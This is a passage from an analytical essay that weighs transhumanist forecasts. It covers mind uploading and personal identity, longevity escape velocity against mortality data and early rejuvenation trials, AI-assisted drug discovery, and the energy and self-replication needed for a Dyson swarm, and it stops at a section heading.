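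Models of the mouse brain have relied less on the wiring of individual animals. Part of the MICrONS team trained a neural network on recordings from the mouse visual cortex to predict how neurons would respond to new films, and it did so successfully. In 2025, the Allen Institute and its partners simulated a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They built the simulation from data about typical cells and connections, so it does not copy any particular mouse.

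Zanichelli and colleagues would call the neural network a simulation, because it matches a brain's outputs without necessarily producing them the same way. An emulation also has to reproduce what causes those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will probably invent one.

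This distinction matters for an easier route to immortality. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent machine might reconstruct dead people from their writings, videos and medical scans. At about 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person deliberately expresses only about two billion bytes in 80 years. Kurzweil's mind file is hundreds of thousands of times larger. Human brains have much in common, so the machine would not need to work out every detail from the records, but it would have to guess any memory that left no trace in them.

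### Two routes to the same machine

Even a perfect copy might not be the same person. In the first of Kurzweil's two thought experiments on this problem, someone scans his brain while he sleeps and starts a copy on a computer. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and believes it is Ray Kurzweil. If someone then told the original that the copy worked and his old brain was no longer needed, he would object that he is still here, so the copy must be somebody else.

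In the second case, surgeons replace a small part of Kurzweil's brain with an electronic part that works exactly the same way. He feels the same, and his friends notice no difference. The surgeons continue, one part at a time, until his whole brain is electronic. He never seems to die, but the result is an electronic Kurzweil and no biological one, just as if they had made the copy and then destroyed the original.

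These three claims therefore cannot all be true:

- A person does not survive as a copy made by scanning.
- A person survives gradual replacement.
- If two procedures end in the same state, a person survives either both or neither.

Kurzweil's essay does not solve the puzzle. He points out that the body constantly replaces its atoms, so a person cannot be a fixed set of particles and seems more like the pattern water makes as it flows around rocks. This supports the second claim, but his first thought experiment shows that the right pattern may not be enough.

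Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers whether a computer copy of a brain would be conscious at all. He imagines replacing neurons one by one with parts that behave identically. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, people might stop experiencing colour, for example, while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. He finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably remain. People who think consciousness depends on living tissue do not accept the argument. It also assumes perfect replacements, which nobody can make while the behaviour of real neurons is so uncertain.

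Chalmers thinks gradually replacing the brain would probably preserve the person, especially if consciousness continued throughout. He is less sure about scanning and destroying the brain. He leans towards thinking people would survive it, but he would hesitate to try it himself.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought people gave identity too much importance in this puzzle. If the original survives the scan, the original and the copy cannot both be the same person as the one who was scanned, because they would then be the same person as each other. But both continue that person's memories, intentions and character, and Parfit held that this continuity is what matters. On his view, being copied and destroyed is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the copy is strictly someone else.

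*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that people who want to live forever by uploading themselves rely on two conflicting views. They think an upload could be them because they treat a person as a pattern, but they care about surviving because they treat identity as something deeper. If Parfit's answer is right, they need another reason to want their pattern to continue.

Schneider argues that a person can't survive by being scanned and copied. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, discusses a novel in which a dying man pays for an android copy of himself, then finds that he is still in the scanner and still dying. She concludes that survival requires a continuous path through space and time as well as the right pattern, and the android's mind appears to jump from one place to another. This condition less clearly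 rules out gradual replacement, since the brain never leaves the skull. Schneider's doubts about that route are that it may involve too many changes and that microchips might not be conscious.

The third claim may be the easiest to give up. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that whether something remains the same thing can depend on how it reaches its final state. A car survives if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but if the garage scraps the car and builds an identical one, the owner has a new car. During gradual replacement, each state of the brain largely causes the next from within, but this internal chain breaks when a computer runs a scan of the brain instead.

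Weber was answering the computer scientist Keith Wiley and the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who argued in 2016 that no speed of replacement could mark the border between life and death. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, replacing a million a second would take a day, and the rate could keep rising smoothly until the whole brain was replaced at once. Weber explains why speed might matter, but internal causation also comes in degrees, so some rates would still leave it unclear whether the person had survived. That is awkward but not absurd, because many ordinary concepts have unclear borders.

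In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 54 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person whose brain was replaced with a digital emulation would die, while 27 per cent chose the view that the person would survive.

The most practical route is to slice and scan a preserved brain, which researchers are learning to do, but fewer of these arguments support it than any other route. It would count as survival for Parfit's purposes, possibly for Chalmers, and not for Schneider or Weber. Gradual replacement has a stronger case, but it would need billions of tiny devices that could each learn how one neuron behaves and replace it while the brain kept working. Chalmers says he would choose gradual replacement if he could, but that it may not be available in his lifetime.

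## Lifespans that lengthen faster than people age

Someone who hopes to move into a machine has to stay alive until the machine exists. Similarly, someone who wants to live for centuries needs each treatment for ageing to keep them alive until a better one arrives, but does not need a complete cure now. Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine extends remaining life at least as fast as ageing uses it up. Kurzweil now expects people to reach it by 2032, when he will be 84.

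### Buying time

In *Escape Velocity*, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) argued that his colleagues were too pessimistic because they had the wrong kind of treatment in mind. They hoped for pills that imitate a very low-calorie diet, which lengthens the lives of rodents and dogs, and often predicted that such pills would extend human life by 20 per cent. De Grey doubted even that, because he expected on evolutionary grounds that the diet would add little more time to the life of a long-lived species than to that of a short-lived one. If it gives a mouse several extra months, it would give a person not much more.

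Aubrey de Grey proposed repairing the damage of ageing instead of slowing its build-up. He sorted the damage into seven kinds, including the loss of cells that the body does not replace and the waste that collects inside cells, and thought each had a foreseeable remedy. The first remedies could be quite imperfect. If they added 30 per cent to healthy life, the first patients would have about 20 more years to benefit from a second generation of treatments, which might add another 30 per cent.

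Suppose a treatment gives a woman of 60 the body of a 40-year-old. At typical death rates in rich countries, her chance of surviving the next 20 years rises from roughly 70 per cent to well over 90. At 80 she has the body of a 60-year-old, and needs a new treatment to take off another 20 years. If it arrives 40 years after the first, her body will have aged to 80 by then, and the first treatment will only have postponed an ordinary old age. Each treatment must remove at least as many years of ageing as the next one takes to arrive, or her body will grow older overall.

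Later treatments also have a harder job. If the first one repairs six of the seven kinds of damage, the woman still has 80 years' worth of the seventh. De Grey expected researchers to find such problems before patients suffered from them, and by a growing margin. But his argument assumes that progress continues indefinitely, so a few good treatments followed by a long gap would not be enough.

### How fast death rates have to fall

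An adult's risk of dying within a year doubles with about every eight years of age, a rise of 9 per cent a year. To keep a person's risk level as they age, medical progress must cut death rates at every age by about 8.3 per cent each calendar year, since 1.09 × 0.917 ≈ 1. De Grey used a rounder figure of 10 per cent.

If death rates at every age fall at a continuous rate *r*, a person's yearly risk after *t* years is

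risk = starting risk × e^((0.087 − r) × t)

where *e* is the constant 2.718. The table applies this to people who are 60 now and have a 0.7 per cent risk of dying in the coming year, roughly the Western European average.

| Yearly fall in death rates | Age by which half have died |
|---|---|
| None | 86 |
| 1.5% | 89 |
| 5% | 103 |
| 7% | 122 |
| 8.3% | 159 |
| 10% | never |

In the last row, the risk of death falls so quickly that about 69 per cent of the group would never die. In reality, the risk could not fall to zero, because accidents and violence would remain. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for example, would kill half of any group in about 690 years.

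The ages rise slowly at first and then very steeply. De Grey concluded from this that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The older person would already be frail when the treatments arrived, and would face many years of high risk that the younger one avoided.

Actual death rates have fallen much more slowly. In *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) studied 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. They measured how quickly the probability of dying fell within three age ranges.

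| Age range | Men, 1992–2019 | Women, 1992–2019 | Men, 2010s | Women, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 54 | 2.3% a year | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 55 to 74 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 75 to 84 | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

For the oldest group, the underlying death rates fell slightly faster than these probabilities, but progress would still have to be about five times as fast to reach 8.3 per cent.

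Kurzweil defines the threshold as a year of life expectancy gained per calendar year, which is nearly the same as the other version. If death rates fall by 8.3 per cent in a year, people of 70 have about the same risk of dying as people of 69 had a year earlier. When this happens at every age, life expectancy rises by about a year. By the same rule, a fall of 1.5 per cent adds 64 days, close to the yearly gains of 89 days for men and 60 for women that Bonnet and colleagues found.

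The two versions give different results when young children benefit most. Preventing infant deaths greatly raises life expectancy at birth without extending any adult's life, and this explains much of the rise in the early twentieth century. Including those decades in a trend in life expectancy at birth therefore makes escape velocity look closer than it is.

### Kurzweil's dates

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil treated longevity as another exponential trend. He wrote that human lifespan grew by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth. By 2001, he said, it was growing by "almost a half a year every year", and the gain would exceed a full year per year "within ten years".

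The half-year figure for the annual gain in life expectancy was about twice the true one. Bonnet and colleagues found that life expectancy in Western Europe rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women between 1992 and 2005. American life expectancy rose more slowly, from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.8 in 2019, or 38 days a year. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that women's life expectancy in whichever country held the record had risen by a steady three months a year for 160 years, so the trend in the leading countries was linear rather than exponential.

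Kurzweil's deadline of 2011 passed while gains in life expectancy were shrinking. In the 2010s, life expectancy in Western Europe rose by an average of 65 days a year for men and 40 for women, but by 2018–19 the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days.

His new date also relies on a high starting point. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* explains his forecast with a present gain of about five months a year. *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, also an optimist, puts the gain at three months. The Western European average in the 2010s was less than two months. If the gain is still at that level, it has to grow sevenfold by 2032, doubling about every two years.

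Kurzweil does not promise immortality, since he expects people still to die from accidents, violence and infections (Gefen, 2026, *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*). He also has a personal stake in when escape velocity arrives. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine*, a 2025 essay, describes him taking numerous pills to improve his chance of living to see the next stage of medicine, and gives Steve Jobs as an example of someone who died too soon. Kurzweil's forecast has slipped by 21 years in 25 years. Another delay of that size would put escape velocity in 2053, when he would be 105.

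### Whether life expectancy has a ceiling

Jay Olshansky, who studies population health at the University of Illinois Chicago, is the best-known critic of such forecasts. According to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, he argued in 1990 that life expectancy was approaching a ceiling of about 85 years and that the largest gains were over.

In 2024 Olshansky and three colleagues tested this against death records from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, about the pace of the twentieth century and less than a third of escape velocity. They found that no population had kept up that pace. Gains had slowed almost everywhere,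 though Hong Kong and South Korea did somewhat better than the rest.

*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports estimates that, at recent death rates, an average of 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys would live to 100. The figures were highest in Hong Kong, at 12.8 and 4.4 per cent, and in the United States they were 3.1 and 1.3 per cent. For comparison, Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that radical life extension would have meant 6 per cent of women in Japan living to 150.

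Each extra year of life expectancy also requires a larger fall in death rates than the last. To raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, death rates at all ages would have to fall by 9.5 per cent, close to the 8.3 per cent that the eight-year doubling implies. To raise women's from 88 to 89, death rates would have to fall by 20.3 per cent. The simple rule may therefore understate how difficult escape velocity would be to reach for the longest-lived groups. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most of today's major causes of death.

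Few of Olshansky's critics dispute the data. De Grey objects to the paper's title, which calls radical life extension in this century implausible. He agrees that lifespans will rise by no more than another decade without fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but says the paper gives no reason to think such breakthroughs will not happen. The paper says that the limits it describes are "not brick walls" and leave room for treatments that target ageing, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Olshansky has shown that ordinary medicine is not on course to lengthen lifespans faster than people age, but his results offer little evidence about treatments that have not yet been tried in people.

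In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad says the paper changes nothing about the bet. Both men had agreed that Austad could win only if a breakthrough came, probably by the middle of the century.

The European data give some reason to doubt that biology explains the slowdown. Bonnet and colleagues found that progress slowed most between the ages of 55 and 74, and most sharply in regions that were already behind. A natural limit should produce roughly the opposite pattern, slowing progress first among the very old and in the places where people live longest. They suggest smoking, alcohol, poor diet and the economic troubles after 2008 as possible causes. The record for male life expectancy, held by different regions over time, rose by 96 days a year in the 2010s, up from 64 in the 1990s. That is still only about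 a quarter of the gain Kurzweil's threshold requires, which is a full year of life expectancy every year.

### Longer-lived mice

De Grey named a laboratory result that he thought would change public opinion overnight. Researchers would take mice of a long-lived strain, wait until they had lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and then triple the time they had left. A mouse that would have died at three would live to five. He gave this a high probability within ten years if the research received perhaps $100 million a year. He thought effective human therapies would take at least 25 years and possibly 100, which would put them between 2029 and 2104.

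No laboratory has published such a result, with or without the money. The table compares the target with some of the strongest findings in normal mice.

| Treatment | Age at start | Effect on lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| De Grey's target | 24 months | Remaining life tripled; total up 67% |
| Rapamycin (2009) | 20 months | Age at which 90% had died up 14% in females, 9% in males |
| Rapamycin with trametinib (2025) | 6 months | Median up 35% in females, 27% in males |
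| Three reprogramming genes (2024) | 28 months | Median remaining life up 109%; total up about 7% |

Rapamycin, an immune suppressant that helps prevent transplant rejection, and trametinib, a cancer drug, both act on the signals that make cells grow. The result with reprogramming genes shows why the choice of measure matters. Treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. The treatment more than doubled their remaining lifespan, but because the mice were already near the end of their lives, this added about ten weeks.

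Mutant mice have lived longer than any treated mice. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record, a dwarf that could not respond to growth hormone, died a week before its fifth birthday. But it had the mutation from conception, so the same approach can't help people who are already alive.

Nobody knows how much of a mouse's gain a person would get. A 30 per cent increase would be about 25 years in people if the percentage carried over, but less than a year if only the extra months did. Comparisons between species suggest that the lower end is more likely. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. The best drugs for mice add about a third. De Grey argues that repair should escape this pattern because it does not depend on a response to hunger. The case for repair in mice is still mostly theoretical, because rapamycin, the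 most reliable drug so far, slows ageing more than it repairs damage.

### The first reprogramming trial

The treatment closest to de Grey's idea of rejuvenation is partial reprogramming. Most cells keep their DNA largely intact throughout life, but they gradually become worse at switching on the right genes. In 2006 the Japanese biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Doing that inside the body would be disastrous, because a nerve cell that loses its identity stops working and may form a tumour. Researchers therefore leave out the gene most closely linked to cancer, use the other three (OCT4, SOX2 and KLF4) for a limited time, and hope the cell becomes younger while remaining the same type.

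In 2020, Sinclair's laboratory used the three genes to regrow damaged optic nerves and restore sight in mice. Life Biosciences (2026), a Boston company he co-founded, announced in June that it had treated its first human patient. In the treatment, which Ledford (2026) describes in *World-first*, doctors inject a harmless virus into one eye to carry the genes into the cells that form the optic nerve. The genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline, so doctors can stop the treatment by stopping the pills. The company plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma, and later some with NAION, a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve.

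Life Biosciences released its first results in October 2026. Three people with glaucoma had received the lowest dose and taken doxycycline for eight weeks, and none had a serious side effect. In two of them, at least 28 per cent of the points on a standard visual field test improved by more than four decibels. The safety board allowed the company to triple the dose. The main measurements should be complete in May 2027, according to The News International's *FDA clears first age-reversal gene therapy trial for vision loss*.

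The safety result is useful, but the improvement in vision is very weak evidence that the treatment works. The trial has no untreated group, scores at damaged points often vary by several decibels between tests, and people tend to do better with practice. The company's figures also haven't been peer-reviewed.

Success in the eye would also leave most of the problem unsolved. An eye is small and closed off, and a tumour there is less likely to kill than one in the liver. Optic nerve cells don't divide, but much of the body is made of cells that do. A whole-body treatment would have to reach trillions of them without making even a few cancerous. The company's chief scientist, Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, told Ledford that whole-body rejuvenation is a hope for "someday". Pete Williams, an eye researcher in Melbourne, sees a much bigger question in whether the treated cells are truly younger.

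Sinclair is working on a pill, SL-100, that might reach every cell. Its ingredients are secret. Griffin reports that in a small, unfinished study of mice bred to age very fast, average lifespan rose by 25 per cent, but the median rose by only 15.4 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Another Harvard group tried a chemical cocktail on whole mice, and it either did nothing or poisoned them, depending on the dose.

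### Drugs designed with AI

Kurzweil expects a sudden change mainly because of AI. He says computers will generate millions of possible treatments for every problem, test them all, and run the human trials on "simulated humans" by 2030.

AI has already shortened the early stages of drug development. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose a target and design a drug, rentosertib, which was ready for safety testing in about 18 months. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that mostly affects older people. In a 12-week trial in China, which the company and its partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Only 18 of the 71 patients received that dose, so a larger trial has to confirm the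 result.

Zasocitinib, which scientists found with the help of physical simulations and machine learning, has gone further in testing. Takeda reported in late 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two large trials against the skin disease psoriasis. Both drugs are promising for particular diseases, but neither company tested its drug as a way to extend life.

Most drugs that enter human trials fail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52 per cent passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and 29 per cent of those passed phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works. Of the drugs that reached the large phase 3 trials, 58 per cent passed, and regulators approved 91 per cent of those submitted to them. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering phase 1 about an 8 per cent chance of approval.

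In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues examined drugs that AI had helped to discover. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1 trials, 21 had succeeded, but only four of the ten that had finished phase 2 had done so. If those rates hold and success rates in later stages stay the same, about 18 per cent of such drugs would reach patients, more than double the previous share. The lower success rate in phase 2 suggests that AI has so far been better at designing safe molecules with suitable drug properties than at identifying which biological target a drug must act on to cure a disease, although ten drugs are too few to be sure.

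AI improves the speed of drug development less than its yield. Approved drugs took an average of about ten and a half years from their first human trial to approval, after perhaps five years of laboratory work. Even if AI cut the laboratory time to zero, the whole process would be only about a third shorter.

### Simulated patients

Simulated trials would remove the longest delay, and in a few areas they already work. Since 2008, American regulators have accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for the software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator's designers could check it against thousands of real measurements, because blood sugar responds to insulin within hours and a sensor can measure it every few minutes.

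To build a simulated person who responds correctly to a new anti-ageing drug, researchers need to know how every important tissue changes over decades and how the drug alters those changes. Existing records cannot show the drug's long-term effects, because nobody has yet taken such a drug over several decades. A simulator could still help reject bad candidates, such as drugs that would obviously damage the liver. But if it predicted that a treatment would add 20 years of life, the only way to check would be to try the treatment and wait. Models still cannot reproduce all the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, so a trustworthy simulation of an ageing human body by 2030 looks very unlikely.

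### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more careful case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects powerful AI to do the work of biologists, including designing and directing experiments as well as analysing data. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that many more minds could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. This would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He lists a human lifespan of 150, double today's, among the results. People might then reach escape velocity, he writes, though nobody can guarantee that this is biologically possible.

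At the Western European pace of the 2010s, life expectancy would rise by about 14 years in a century. A tenfold acceleration would fit that gain into ten years, or 1.4 years per year, which is above Kurzweil's threshold. But some of the progress in the 2010s came from people smoking less and earning more, which AI in laboratories would not speed up. Even if all of it sped up, the total gain would still be about 14 years instead of the 75 that Amodei has in mind.

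Amodei calls a doubling of lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He acknowledges that this rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, which is a different task. An adult's risk of death now doubles every eight years, so moving the typical age at death from 80 to 150 would require people of every age to have the death rate of those 70 years younger, which is about 430 times lower. Alternatively, medicine could slow the rise in risk so that it doubles only every 22 years from the age of 30.

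He also says that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that a large effect shows up quickly. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year. In Pfizer's trial of more than 40,000 people, the first 170 confirmed cases took only months to accumulate, and 162 of them were in the placebo group.

The next table shows how far this applies to ageing, based on a hypothetical five-year trial in 70-year-olds. Half of them take a placebo, and the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect on death rates at the usual standard of evidence.

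| What the treatment does | Deaths needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the body 10 years younger at once | 42 | 600 |
| Cuts death rates by 10% | 2,800 | 30,000 |
| Slows ageing by a fifth from now on | 17,000 | 170,000 |

Amodei is right about the first row. True rejuvenation would be so obvious that a trial smaller than many ordinary ones could prove it within five years. The drug in the last row would also be a historic success, but after five years its users would have aged only one year less than everyone else, a difference almost no trial is large enough to detect. Drugs like rapamycin seem more likely to belong in that row. AI could therefore speed up testing far more for a spectacular treatment than for a good one, such as the modest early treatments that de Grey's plan relies on to keep people alive until better ones arrive.

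### Measuring age without waiting for deaths

Biomarkers, measurements used in place of the final outcome, could shorten all these trials. Amodei guesses that a reliable biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing missing. The leading candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical tags on DNA. An influential early clock, published by Steve Horvath in 2013, uses 353 DNA sites and typically estimates a person's age to within about four years.

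A clock that measures age accurately may not be a good guide to treatment. Grey hair also tracks age, but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life. The tags might cause ageing or only accompany it, in which case a drug could reset them while the arteries went on hardening. This problem is especially acute for reprogramming, because it acts directly on the tags that the clocks measure.

Doctors have wrongly assumed before that treating a warning sign would save lives. They once gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large American trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients taking either of two of these drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die as those on a placebo.

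To trust an aging clock, researchers would have to show that treatments which turn it back also prevent deaths. That requires a trial that runs until enough participants have died, and the result might not apply to a drug that works in another way. AI could help find better clocks in existing blood samples, some of which come from people whose later health and date of death are on record. This would show which clocks predict death in untreated people, but it would not replace the trial.

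If people are to reach escape velocity by 2032 on the evidence of a five-year trial, that trial would have to start by 2027 and test a treatment for the whole body. By late 2026, partial reprogramming had been tried in people only in the eyes of a few glaucoma patients.

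## Capturing the energy of a star

Minds that run on computers need electricity, and so does every further round of self-improvement. Better chips can do much more computing with the same amount of electricity, but there is a limit. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. The minimum is *k* × *T* × ln 2, where *k* is the Boltzmann constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

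An Nvidia H100 chip uses roughly 120 million times that much energy for one 8-bit calculation. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, efficiency could double just 27 more times. On Kurzweil's curve, a $1,000 computer would need more than a kilowatt by 2043, however well engineers had designed it. After that, twice as much computing takes twice as much power, unless computers stop erasing bits. Computers that keep improving themselves must eventually need more power than their planet can supply. The largest source nearby is the Sun, which emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

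### Dyson's swarm and Kardashev's scale

The idea of using a star's whole output came from a proposal for finding aliens. Dyson reasoned in his 1960 paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* that any civilisation astronomers could detect would probably be millions of years old. Its industry would have grown until it ran short of matter or energy. He pointed out that industry growing at 1 per cent a year expands by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years.

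Dyson then checked that a solar system like ours has enough material. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a layer two to three metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. The finished sphere would hide the star but would have to give off the star's energy as heat, mostly at infrared wavelengths of around 10 micrometres. He was suggesting that astronomers look for this glow, not predicting that people would build such a sphere.

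Some readers thought Dyson meant a solid shell. He replied that a shell was "mechanically impossible" and that he meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, explains that one problem with a uniform shell is that nothing keeps it centred, because the star's pull on its different parts cancels out wherever the star is inside it. After a small push, the shell would drift until it hit the star. Each collector in a swarm stays in its own orbit, as a planet does. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson later called the sphere "a little joke" and was amused that it had made him famous.

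Kardashev's 1964 scale sorts civilisations by how much power they use. Type I uses about as much as humanity did at the time, Type II the output of a star, and Type III the output of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later added fractional types, setting Type 1 at 10^16 watts and each further type 10^10 times higher. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which makes it Type 0.73 on his scale.

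### Forty-four doublings

The Sun's output is about 19 trillion times what humanity uses, a gap of 44 doublings.

| Growth in energy use | Doubling time | Time to match the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year (Dyson's example) | 70 years | 3,100 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 1,500 years |
| 2.4% (average since the mid-1960s) | 29 years | 1,300 years |
| 16.5% | 4.5 years | 200 years |
| 36% | 2.3 years | 100 years |

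The last two rows show what Kurzweil expects. In his 2001 essay he wrote that a civilisation with our level of radio technology needs "no more than one century, two at the most" to reach Type II. For that to happen, energy use would have to double 6 to 13 times as often as it has since the 1960s. It has risen by about half since he wrote. To reach Type II by 2101, it would now have to double every 20 months.

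The essay defines Type II as the ability to transmit at 10^25 watts, about a fortieth of the Sun's output, which brings the target only five doublings closer. A larger weakness is that Kurzweil takes the timetable from his model of growth in computing power per dollar. Computing has improved enormously while each chip's energy use has risen only modestly, so its record is weak evidence of how fast people can build power stations.

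Most of the growth would also have to happen away from Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Six more doublings would raise consumption to about 60 times today's level. If nuclear reactors or power beamed from space supplied that much, they would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they use sunlight that was arriving anyway. But all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would allow only 13 doublings from present use. The other 31 would have to happen in space, where there is almost no industry yet.

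### Factories that build factories

An economy that has to wait for new workers to grow up cannot grow anywhere near 16 or 36 per cent a year. A self-replicating factory would avoid that delay because it would make all its own parts, including the robots that run it.

Living things show that fast self-replication is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours, and argues that the robot population might double in months. Self-copying machines could also be much slower. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a cautious 1980 design for a 500-tonne space probe that would take 500 years to copy itself. At that pace, 44 doublings would take 22,000 years.

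The most detailed recent estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), which assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and can therefore control robots too. Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, to calculate how fast the industries could expand together if they made their own robot workers. He estimates that output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

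Reinvestment explains most of the difference from today. Suppose machines worth $100 can make another $100 of machines in a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If their owners reinvest everything, the stock of machines doubles every year. If they reinvest half, it grows by 50 per cent a year and doubles every 20 months, which matches Binder's figure. At present people consume about four-fifths of output, partly because extra factories would have nobody to run them.

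At one doubling every one to two years, 44 doublings would take 44 to 88 years, which is within Kurzweil's century. But Binder's tables describe an economy that has air, water, ores and roads, and he does not apply them to space. He also expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

One of his replies to critics is much more convincing for growth on Earth than for capturing a star's energy. He says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, and by then engineers would probably have automated the rest. Twenty-fold growth is a huge change for an economy, but it is only about four of the 44 doublings. After that, the expansion would still stop early if even one task in a thousand needed a person.

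Robots may also arrive much later than AI that can do office work. In an example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), computers can take over a mental task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The gap arises because the example assumes that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the supply of computing grows by 22 per cent a year. If the supply doubled every year instead, the physical task would take about 27 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted. It leaves open how strongly governments will regulate AI and how much physical bottlenecks will slow production.

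### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg apply self-replication to a Dyson swarm. They chose Mercury as the source of material because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, use the power to mine rock, launch it into space and turn it into mirrors and other collectors. The collectors would beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining.

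The plan assumes that:

- a third of the sunlight collected reaches the machines as useful power
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet
- half the material is suitable for collectors
- turning it into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years
- the machines need no human labour.

Under these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts, of which 300 million go to lifting material off Mercury. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine million joules, so the machines lift 34 kilograms a second. In five years they lift enough for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors. If each batch were ready at the end of a five-year cycle, the collecting area would grow almost 700-fold per cycle, and the collectors would surround the Sun in just under six cycles, or about 29 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation gives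 31 years, with most of the planet taken apart in the last four.

They say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback works. This is true of the yield, since the job would still take only about a century if each square kilometre produced only seven more square kilometres per cycle. But the cycle time does matter, because the job would take nearly three centuries if each cycle took 50 years.

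Heat is a more serious problem. The blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that by the end the swarm would be sending a large part of the Sun's power to one small planet. If all of that power turned into heat there, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000.

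The machines would have to limit their power so that the surface could radiate away the waste heat without getting hot enough to melt them. Even if half the energy went into lifting material off the planet, dismantling it would take about 50 years with the surface at 4,000 kelvin, 850 years at 2,000 kelvin and nearly 14,000 years at 1,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting, which could make the work take up to nine times as long.

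Thinner collectors would solve most of this problem. Half of Mercury's mass is enough for collectors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame is more likely. If the film and frame together weighed a hundredth as much as the thick version, builders would need only about 1 per cent of the planet. At 2,000 kelvin, lifting that material would take about 14 years instead of 850, so waste heat doesn't rule out a swarm within Kurzweil's two centuries. The plan depends much more on the fully automatic factory, which nobody has built even on Earth.

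### How much a star could compute

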